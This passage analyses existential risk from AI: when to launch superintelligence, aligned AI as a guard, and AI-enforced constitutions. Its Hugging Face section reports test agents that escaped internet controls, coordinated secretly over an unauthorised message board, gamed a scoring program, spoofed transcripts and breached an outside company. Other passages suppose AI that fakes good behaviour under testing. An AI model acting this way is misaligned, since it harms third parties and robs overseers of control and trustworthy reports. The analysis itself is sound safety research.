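The objection about future people bears most on existential risk. Bostrom mentions an earlier model, published by Damon Binder in 2021, that weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching for humanity as a whole. In that model, the danger of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, and individual deaths do not count. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is rising at the same percentage rate as background dangers are lowering humanity's chance of surviving until launch.

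Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20 per cent existential risk, that this risk shrinks by a tenth each year, and that all other existential risk comes to 0.1 per cent a year, which is about what Ord's estimates imply. Waiting the first year cuts the AI risk by two percentage points and adds only 0.1 of a point of other risk. After about 30 years the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, and another year of waiting removes only about 0.1 of a point, so waiting no longer reduces the total risk.

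| | Launch now | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk at launch | 20% | 19% | 1% |
| Chance that humanity comes through safely | 80% | 81% | 96% |
| Share of people now alive who live to see the launch | 100% | 98% | 47% |

Given the same facts about safety, the best delay before launching superintelligence is 8 months for the people now alive and 30 years for humanity. The difference is due entirely to the yearly loss from waiting, which is 2.5 per cent if ordinary deaths count and 0.1 per cent if only extinction does. Waiting 30 years raises the chance of a safe outcome by about 15 percentage points, but more than half of the people now alive would die before the launch.

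The risk also depends on who decides when to launch. A government that put the chance of its own destruction at 1 per cent a year would launch after about eight years, when the AI risk was 9 per cent. Publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger to humanity if it made the system safe enough to persuade such a government to launch, but still far riskier than it would be after a longer wait.

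Bostrom's formula gives the same 30 years if yearly extinction rates replace death rates, with *m*₀ at 0.1 per cent and *m*₁ at zero. Setting *m*₁ to zero assumes that superintelligence would end the time of perils, and the calculation provides no support for that assumption. If superintelligence removed only half of the extinction risk from other sources, the best launch date would be about seven years later, but humanity would then last only about 2,000 years on average. If it removed none of that risk, no launch date would be worthwhile.

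McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reached a more cautious conclusion by comparing state risks with step risks. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's figures, he put the combined state risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and nature at about 0.003 per cent a year. On these estimates, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

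McAleese thinks the best argument for building superintelligence quickly is the danger from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other and unforeseen human-caused dangers add up to a risk of about 8 per cent over the century. An aligned superintelligence that arrived first could help humanity through those dangers, whereas if it arrived last, humanity would have to survive them all without its help and then face the AI risk as well. But hurrying would also leave less time for safety research. McAleese therefore prefers to change the order by slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, without rushing to build AI. Spread evenly over the century, the whole 8 per cent comes to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so by his own numbers, delay is better as long as each year of research still lowers AI risk by a full point.

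He also argues that the danger should end after a successful launch, because an aligned superintelligence is by definition not a source of existential risk and, being superintelligent, can eliminate all the others. This argument is too quick, since an aligned AI can still serve a tyrant, and the definition doesn't guarantee that it or its successors will stay aligned.

### One transition or many

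All of these models have a launch date. Bostrom admits in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only a long series of improvements and deployments, but he expects his main points to apply in that case too. Whether they do depends on where the danger comes from.

The economist Li Gan has a way of separating the possibilities. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at almost every intellectual task. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control. The hazard rate at any moment is

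[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × e^(−*S*)

where *F* is the capability of the best model, speed is how fast *F* is rising, and *S* is the stock of knowledge about safety. The first term, *h*, is a state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in operation. The second, *k*, is a step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties. Slower development means more months of state hazard, while the total step hazard stays the same because the lab still climbs the same distance. Slowing down therefore helps only if people use the time to learn how to make models safer.

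Gan illustrates this with the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development runs at full speed for 18 months. He stresses that these figures are not estimates, and that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, limits on research that lengthened the period from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If safety research were as productive as the scenario supposes, a 12-month pause devoted to it at the start would cut the chance to 15 per cent.

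In Gan's main scenario, pausing early is better than waiting until the final stage to slow down, because what researchers learn during the pause protects every later model. By the last two months, an extra month of delay at the usual level of safety work does more harm than good, since the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to be protected. The best time to pause is later if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. In that case, a pause beginning in the tenth month leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 30 per cent for one at the start. Late delay is also more valuable if the danger continues after the 18 months, because the extra knowledge then protects everything that follows.

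His main calculation leaves out that later danger because he assumes that the hazard ends once the strongest AI model is complete, for example because a system still under human control helps to align its successors. So even though he built his model of the risk to separate the two kinds of danger, he assumes eventual safety rather than deriving it. If the state hazard instead continues for as long as powerful AI is in use, the risk goes away only if safety knowledge keeps accumulating.

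The step hazard may not end either. Suppose that humanity survives the first superintelligence and that each later generation brings a fresh 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The chance of surviving *n* generations is 0.99^*n*, which falls below one half after 69 generations. That takes 69 years with one new generation a year, and about 35 years with two. Under the earlier calculation, it was right to launch at roughly this level of risk after a 30-year wait, but a risk that is acceptable for a single launch could still be disastrous if people had to take it with every generation.

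The patient may still be at risk after the operation. Unlike earlier work that treats powerful AI as a one-off risk, *The Economics of p(doom)* argues that an AI aligned when it takes over decisions could still cause a catastrophe later. People may discover that they had misunderstood what was good for them, or the AI may change its goals as it improves itself or builds a successor. Safety would then require the AI to be corrigible as well as aligned, meaning that its goals can be corrected in light of new information without being corrupted.

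The paper calculates the risk from early misalignment separately from the risk of later failure. Suppose that powerful AI arrives, that it takes control, that it is misaligned and that, if aligned at first, it is not corrigible, each with a probability of one half. The chance of catastrophe is then 12.5 per cent from early misalignment and another 6.25 per cent from later failure. In one of the more hopeful illustrations, AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 per cent chance of taking control and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of being misaligned. The chance that it cannot be corrected stays at one half. Early failure then accounts for 9 percentage points of risk and later failure for 10.5. The inputs are only illustrative, but they show that most of the risk could remain after a successful launch.

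AI could fail later without being hostile. In the growth model of *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, the hazard rises through pollution, new weapons, or a world so strange that people lose their sense of purpose. A corrigible AI would notice the danger and spend more on safety. An AI whose values were locked in before anyone knew of the problem might spend nothing, in which case extinction would eventually become certain. In another scenario, the AI stops working, and people have to survive without the machines that fed them and that they no longer understand. The paper's best case, with an aligned and corrigible AI, has zero risk only because it leaves out dangers unrelated to AI.

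Humanity could still survive repeated transitions. If the risk began at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth with each generation, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving an endless series of them. Its chances depend on whether each system is safer than the last. People might achieve this through research and testing, or the first aligned system might do it by checking its successors and stopping unsafe rivals. If the first aligned system could do this, it would be fair to describe superintelligence as a single risky operation.

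## Aligned AI as a guard against hostile AI

Some hope that an aligned superintelligence would check its successors and stop unsafe rivals. On this argument, if a developer builds the first superintelligence and succeeds in aligning it, that system would for a time be more capable than any other AI. It would use that time to work out how hostile systems could arise, watch for them, and shut them down while they are still weak. It would also help design its own replacements to keep its lead. Later developers might still build misaligned systems, but none of those systems would get far enough to cause a catastrophe.

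Shulman's sixth reason for expecting safety is that aligned AI could guard against hostile AI. If he is right, the risk from AI falls from something like Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 to almost nothing soon after the first aligned superintelligence arrives, and stays there as long as the guard works. The argument is attractive mainly because it does not require later developers to be careful, and nobody knows how to make every developer careful forever.

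### What the guard needs

The argument depends on four premises:

- The guard stays aligned while it learns and when newer systems replace it.
- It keeps its lead, or can beat a hostile system that has caught up.
- It can prevent a catastrophe without winning every single encounter.
- Its owners let it act.

People hope AI can help them keep the guard aligned. They would first align a system about as capable as they are, which may be feasible because checking work is usually easier than producing it. That system would help them align a slightly stronger one, and so on, so that people would never have to align a superintelligence unaided. But a subtly misaligned system could pass its flaw to the next one, which it would help train and check. The plan therefore depends heavily on how accurately engineers can copy and check an AI's goals.

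An aligned AI's lead over a hostile rival depends on the pace of progress. If ability doubles every four months, a rival a year behind has an eighth of the aligned AI's ability, but a rival three months behind has about three-fifths. Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months. A lead also shrinks when progress slows. Near technological maturity there is little left to discover, so latecomers catch up and the aligned AI has to win without being more capable. It might still win, because an established AI could run on far more computers than a newcomer.

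If a hostile AI must acquire computers, money and weapons before it can threaten everyone, an aligned AI has several chances to catch it and could miss some of them without disaster. But if one hidden step is enough, such as releasing an engineered germ, a single miss could be fatal.

An aligned AI that protects only its owner's network cannot stop a hostile system in a foreign laboratory. To stop one, it would need access to other people's machines, and its owners would have to get other governments' consent or be willing to act without it. An AI with that much access could also help its owners seize power, so everyone else has good reason to refuse it that access.

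### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways in which humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years into four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
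- **Oversight:** some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

The three philosophers count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, shrinks drastically for thousands of years, or loses the ability to make meaningful choices. They do not include a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives, so they count fewer outcomes as catastrophes than Ord does.

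They treat the four possibilities as layers of safety, any one of which is enough. They estimate the risk by multiplying together the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows their examples, and its last column recalculates the result assuming that oversight never works.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed | Destroyed if oversight never works |
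|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 36% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 53.2% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unjustified and put the risk at 5 per cent or more. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 per cent can estimate the risk at below 5 per cent only if they also think alignment and oversight together have more than a 75 per cent chance of preventing catastrophe when neither plateau happens.

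The guard argument does not fit neatly into these layers because the table treats either alignment or oversight as enough to save humanity, whereas a guard must be aligned and also oversee everything else. With the alignment fan's figures, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving powerful AI if either is enough, but only a 20 per cent chance if it needs both. Supporters of the argument would answer that a 40 per cent chance of successful oversight is much too low for their kind of oversight, because the overseer would be an aligned superintelligence rather than people with monitoring tools.

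### Keeping watch for thousands of years

Cappelen and his co-authors think oversight is unlikely to work for that long, and most of their reasons also apply to an AI guard. Safety measures depend on what they call bottlenecks, such as the programmers who write the monitoring code, the officials who make the rules, or a shutdown switch, and each of these sometimes fails. Small risks add up over thousands of years, and the systems people need to guard against keep getting stronger, so the protection would have to be nearly perfect.

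However, fallible checks can be very reliable in combination. Suppose that hostile systems make a million attempts per century to cause a catastrophe, and that each attempt must get past ten checks, each of which catches nine attempts in ten. If the checks fail independently, one attempt in ten billion gets through, and the risk is about 0.01 per cent per century, the level in the bottom row of Thorstad's table. But if one attempt in a million exploits a flaw that all ten checks share, the risk is 63 per cent per century. The objection about bottlenecks is therefore most serious when every check relies on the same people, code or AI model.

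The philosophers also consider the reply that AI will improve safety as fast as it increases danger. They argue that even if it does so on average, new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to contain them. Enough of these intervals would eventually prove fatal, as would a small risk from each new generation of AI. They make the same argument about a world in which several hostile AIs happen to hold one another in check.

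The natural answer to this objection is that if the guard acquires each new ability before anyone else, it can prepare a defence before rivals catch up. The dangerous intervals then occur only in the guard's own laboratory, where its alignment is the only protection. The objection still holds if the guard has no such lead.

Their most general worry is that researchers will keep making AI more powerful as long as it causes no serious harm, since giving up a little control may make it much more powerful. They point out that developers have already moved on from many harmless systems in this way. A guard could be lost for the same reason, because its owners might loosen their control to get more out of it. A guard that could refuse its owners would be better protected against this, but people would find it harder to correct if it went wrong.

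### How likely hostile AI is

Cappelen and colleagues expect many powerful AI systems to be hostile, which would increase the need for aligned AI as a guard. They argue that companies will design AI workers to advance some people's interests over others'. They also argue that AI systems will compete with people for energy and other resources, and will resist attempts to control them, because power is useful for almost any goal. Even if an AI had no interest in humanity and left Earth without harming anyone, they expect its developers would build another that stayed.

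In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies to these arguments but not to the objections to oversight. He points out that nation states also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and fight, but that this is not enough to show that they will destroy humanity. Similarly, he says, a father needs some power to look after his children, but it does not follow that more power is always better for him. To make their case, the critics would have to show that for a wide range of goals an AI's best plan is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

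Svarc also finds their evidence of alignment failures thin. Researchers deliberately designed many of the examples in one cited study, and about half the entries in a list of failures from the company DeepMind are older than the training method under criticism. If customers press developers for useful AI, they presumably press even harder for AI that doesn't aim to kill its customers.

Svarc shows that the case against alignment was incomplete, but he does not claim that alignment is likely. The comparison with states is also less reassuring than it looks because a powerful AI, unlike a state, might be able to do without people. In any case, a guard against hostile AI would still be needed. Suppose that alignment has a 90 per cent chance of success, the strong optimist's figure, which Svarc thinks the critics have failed to rule out. Once powerful AI exists, there is still a one in ten chance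 that it will destroy humanity unless something stops it.

### Whether safety measures could make things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that protection of this kind might do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so anyone who gives it to her may be turning a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures resemble the chalk if three things are true:

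- AI will sooner or later cause a serious failure, which they define as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.

An aligned AI that guards against hostile AI could prevent disasters for a long time but make an eventual failure worse. It might stop every hostile system for a century, then fail after people had come to depend on AI for everything. Since the guard would be the most powerful system in the world, a fault in its own alignment would do more damage than a fault in any other system. Its success could also speed up AI development, because investors put more money into a technology that seems safe.

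The argument no longer holds if a serious failure is avoidable. The three philosophers doubt that it is, because safety would have to improve faster than danger, and doing harm is easier than preventing it. They compare safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, while an AI can do great damage without aiming. However, the calculation with ten independent checks shows that a defence can make failure very rare even if its parts are imperfect.

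The argument also weakens if safety measures reduce the damage from a failure. The philosophers concede that fixing handles to the rock face could be a good idea, because handles make climbing safer and give a falling climber something to grab. A guard could work in the same way if it could contain a hostile system that had already escaped, for example by protecting power stations and hospitals from it.

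A third weakness is that the argument looks mainly at the first failure. The philosophers imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it means the first successful attack is much bigger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They answer that AI is different, because a later catastrophe is not certain and an early disaster might teach people how to prevent a later one. They admit that this makes the balance complicated.

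The decisive question is then how much people would learn from an early failure. Suppose that an early AI disaster killed 10,000 people and frightened the world into never building dangerous AI, while a late failure would kill all eight billion. Counting only these deaths, the early disaster would be better unless safety measures cut the chance of the late one below 1 in 800,000. Now suppose that the early disaster had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping development, and that humanity otherwise faced a 50 per cent chance of destruction. The risk of destruction without safety measures would then be 45 per cent, and any safety measures that lowered it would be worth having.

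People probably learn too little from small accidents. Developers who have had one still have their models, computers and knowledge, so they can carry on from where they stopped. *AI Survival Stories* gives examples on both sides. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States. Yet cars kill more than a million people a year, and no government has banned them. Where accidents did hold back a technology, the effect has lasted nowhere near a thousand years.

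### The break-in at Hugging Face

*AI Survival Stories* also suggests that an accident is likely to lead to a ban only if AI clearly caused it and no simple adjustment to the system could have prevented it. An incident in July 2026 met the first condition much better than the second.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable research model for internal use only was mainly responsible, and the models were working under reduced safeguards. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation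 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that the AI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the report, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

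The agents did not need a hostile goal to harm an outside company. In July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's view that the agents were only trying to solve the test by looking for its answers. METR's investigators later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. In either case, they did the harm in the course of an ordinary task. An AI guard ordered to stop hostile AI could overreach in the same way, with far greater powers.

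The incident also bears on the idea of using many AI systems to watch one another. The 1,200 agents did not act as independent checks. Once they could communicate, a bad idea could spread among them, and more than half joined the attack. A passage quoted under an online version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, shows at least one agent judging another's conduct malicious and declining to take part, but a guard would have to do more than stay out of an attack. The investigators also found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an overseer that relied on the agents' own records would sometimes have been misled.

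People missed chances to prevent the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. This is the kind of human bottleneck Cappelen and his co-authors have in mind. A better AI guard would not have removed it if its owners had ignored its warnings.

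OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. If so, safeguards that could have caught it existed but were not in use. This supports the idea that automated monitoring can catch misbehaving AI, but it is the company's own judgement, made after the event. The report also sets out plans for tighter security, closer monitoring, more alignment work and a better response to incidents. These are sensible repairs, and they are also what *AI Survival Stories* predicts, since people tend to blame an accident on a fault they can correct. Writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator calls the attack a major warning shot and fears that it may be the last.

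The evidence is limited even for present systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. A reader of the online version objected to these restrictions and wanted neutral investigators to have the access that American air-crash investigators have. The incident is even weaker evidence about superintelligence. It makes the danger more believable by showing that capable agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes without anyone training them to be hostile, but it does not show how often a much stronger system would do so. It also did not test whether aligned AI can guard against hostile AI, because no aligned system more capable than the attackers was trying to stop them.

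### Automated alignment researchers

If the plan is for each generation of AI to help align the next, developers can test its first steps on today's models. If a developer gave automated researchers ten known alignment failures and they mitigated all ten, that would suggest the first steps are feasible.

Ten successes would be too few to establish the reliability a guard would need. Researchers who failed one time in four would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The exercise would also begin with failures that people had already identified, whereas a guard would have to find unnoticed ones, including its own. Mitigating a failure may also leave some of it in place.

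People can check a repair to a present-day model by retesting the model, but a misaligned superintelligence might recognise the tests and behave well until it no longer had to. The people checking it would then have to rely on assessments by other AI systems, whose alignment they had established by the same method. Years of success on weaker models could strengthen the evidence that AI can help align somewhat stronger systems, without showing at what level of ability the method would stop working.

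## A constitution enforced by AI

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman give the long argument behind Shulman's example of AI police who enforce treaties for billions of years. They argue that AGI would let people record almost any set of goals, preserve it exactly, and build institutions that pursue it for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. If those goals included a ban on weapons that could end civilization, existential risk might fall very low and stay there for far longer than humans have existed.

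### The four steps

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a short version in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines that after the invention of AGI one country, company, alliance or world government has become militarily dominant, and that it wants some constitution to last for ever. It would then:

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
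2. Give the AGI the means of enforcement. It might run the country itself, or all military and police robots might obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal robots, and consult the AGI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in many places.
4. Reload the original AGI from time to time to check that the systems doing the enforcing still have the goals they started with.

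MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court. A single country could also do this within its borders, and rival powers could use the same method to bind one another by treaty.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible but leave open whether anyone will build it. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, though not necessarily superintelligence. They also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up and let it defend itself. Under those conditions, they are especially confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, unless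 it meets aliens.

### Lock-in and the singleton

Finnveden and his co-authors call a feature of the world locked in once an informed observer, previously very uncertain about its long-run future, could narrow that future to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. Extinction and a constitution that nobody will ever amend both fit this definition.

*The Precipice*, by Ord, defines lock-in as key aspects of civilization's future becoming almost impossible to change. But often somebody could change them and never will, like an immortal dictator who could abolish his own regime at any time. MacAskill regards such cases as central. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a researcher who was starting a group called Formation Research, defines lock-in by duration and counts any feature that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because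 an event can shape the far future without fixing anything in place. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence might matter forever, even if the winner's system of government later changed many times.

The dominant power in MacAskill's example is what Bostrom calls a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine whose subjects hardly notice it. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

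Bostrom thinks the main advantage of a singleton is coordination. Rival states may build a weapon that all of them would prefer not to exist, because each fears that the others will build it first, and a singleton could stop them all. The main disadvantage is that everything depends on the singleton being run well. When a single state is badly run, its citizens can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. A singleton has no neighbours, so these checks would be missing.

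Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons was the long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states and nations. The trend is weak evidence, since it could stop at a handful of large blocs.

### Keeping the goals intact

Writing preserves a lawgiver's words but not his judgement, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a modern technology. An institution with AGI could preserve a whole mind, which might be an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders.

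Such a mind would be a long string of ones and zeros, which error correction can keep exact. The simplest method is to store several copies, compare them regularly, and correct any that disagree with the majority. If errors occur independently in each copy, the chance that most copies are wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies.

Suppose every digit in every copy had a 1 per cent chance of flipping each year, which is far higher than the rate for modern hardware, and engineers repaired the copies once a year by majority vote. With three copies, the majority would get a given digit wrong about once in 3,400 years, and with 11 copies, about once in two billion years. With 31 copies, a mind made of a million billion digits would have a better than 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years without a single wrong digit. Engineers have much more efficient codes than this, and similar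 methods catch errors in computation as well as storage.

Fires and earthquakes would destroy some copies, but the institution could replace them from the others. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. If the risk per century matched Ord's figure for natural dangers, 1 in 10,000, an institution would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilization to do much better. Germs could not infect it, and it could run on nuclear power or stored energy if an asteroid or volcano filled the sky with dust.

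Exact copying does not guarantee that a goal survives use. An AI that enforces a constitution has to learn about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, learning may shift them. The three authors suggest several remedies:

- The institution resets each system often to a state that it has tested thoroughly.
- Less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones and block any catastrophic action.
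- Many copies with slightly different histories judge the same question, and the majority decides.
- Testers put copies through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

They conclude that an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. This is a judgement about machines that nobody has built, and they rate it as less certain than their argument about storage.

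### What ends regimes

Every past government has eventually changed or fallen, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this had specific causes and that AGI could remove each of them.

| Cause | How it has worked | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died | AI systems do not age, and a copy can replace any that fail |
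| Rebellion | Soldiers or police join a coup, or let it happen | Loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers and police |
| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | The dominant power controls new inventions until there is little left to invent |
| Outside enemies | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A singleton has no rivals |

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. On Econlib (2005), he links this to the existence of freer countries, because a regime has to expose its future leaders to them. By contrast, an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they did not age. If Sandberg is right, immortal rulers would not be enough for a lasting regime, and most of the stability would have to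 come from replacing the ruler's human supporters.

A regime that no longer needed human supporters could still face a revolt by everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues say it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world output. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and AGI would probably make the world much richer. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution, or leaving for parts of space it does not control.

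If nobody dominates, several immortal institutions might compete. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, asked whether natural selection would then decide which values survived. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies a related question in a simplified model economy of AI agents with different constitutions. In the model, agents that are simply generous are not stable under evolutionary pressure, and neither are agents that enforce generosity through a limited chain of sanctions. Only open-ended enforcement, in which each rule is backed by a further rule, proved stable. So without a dominant power, a constitution might need particular contents to survive, whatever its founders wanted. MacAskill's answer is that rivals could also coexist indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack, as he thinks it may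 be between star systems.

### Stability without safety

The four steps work equally well for any text. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him, and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, his regime could have lasted indefinitely. It might not have needed much surveillance, because rulers who design the minds of later generations can make them approve of the regime. Good intentions do not remove the danger. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could enforce an agreement for ever, even if both parties came to regret it.

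A permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe. Caplan, on Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, thinks the danger is much lower. Both estimates are personal judgements.

An AI-enforced constitution turns a state risk into a transition risk, since nearly all the remaining danger is that the founders chose the wrong text or the AGI misunderstood it. Suppose that a text adopted today would have a 20 per cent chance of proving disastrous, that another century of discussion would cut this to 10 per cent, and that the scheme would remove every other risk. The founders should then wait if the other risks over that century total less than about 11 per cent. Ord's estimate of total risk is 1 in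 6, which favours adopting the text now. But the scheme requires aligned AGI, so most of the risk from AI may already be over by then, and Ord's other risks add up to only about 9 per cent, which would favour waiting.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which eliminating a risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the future. Terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. Humanity can expect 99 per cent of the future's full value without the government and 95 per cent with it.

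That result assumes the danger lasts only one century. If the same 1 per cent risk came back every century, Thorstad's formula would make the future worth only 99 centuries like this one. A government that held the risk to 0.01 per cent would make it worth about 9,500, even after the 5 per cent loss. The government would be worthwhile unless it destroyed 99 per cent of the value of each century. People who think humanity's perils will otherwise never end therefore have reason to accept a rather bad constitution, which makes it more important to know whether they are right.

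### Alignment has to come first

The first step assumes that someone can align an AGI reliably, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AGI need not be more intelligent than people. A dominant power could ban unaligned competitors, so its own system could be slow and expensive, and researchers could study it for as long as they liked. The AGI's values also need not match the founders' exactly. An AI enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction could decide some borderline cases wrongly, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation. They add that if alignment fails, the likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI.

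Whether the dominant power could take its time aligning AI depends on how it became dominant. If it used AI to get there, it probably had to align its first AGI while rivals were only months behind. Only a power that was already dominant, or an alliance of nearly all the major powers, could work on alignment patiently from the start.

Keeping later generations of AI aligned is a further difficulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems will never help to trample on other countries. Each system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. The paper points out that steering even one AI system reliably is difficult, and that steering many generations would presumably be harder. To protect the constitution from corruption, the scheme would also deliberately suppress people's ability to modify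 an AI's goals, which many researchers regard as a safeguard against accidents, so nobody could correct the constitution's mistakes.

*Against Coercion* (2026) objects that an AI that responds to reasons would regard rules imposed under threat of retraining as outside constraints, pretend to believe in them, and look for ways around them. This assumes that the AI has a standpoint of its own from which to resent the rules. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that developers could shape the AI's goals, in which case it would have no other standpoint. Both outcomes seem possible.

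### Old text, new cases

A constitution that bans dangerous weapons may one day have to deal with a technique its drafters never imagined, one that can be used to make both vaccines and plagues. For such cases, Finnveden and colleagues propose reloading several copies of the original AI and briefing each with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies would then discuss the case. If an argument led the briefed copies to a view that the originals firmly rejected, the institution would treat this as a sign of drift.

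But changing one's mind after hearing a good argument can look exactly like drift. The US Constitution that Madison and Hamilton helped bring about protected slavery for more than 70 years. If they had kept the final say after their deaths, abolition might have counted as drift. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, suggests that a world hegemon would feel the need to justify its values to itself and might reason its way to different values. The three authors accept that institutions that take philosophy seriously might all arrive at similar values. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could preserve their original goals.

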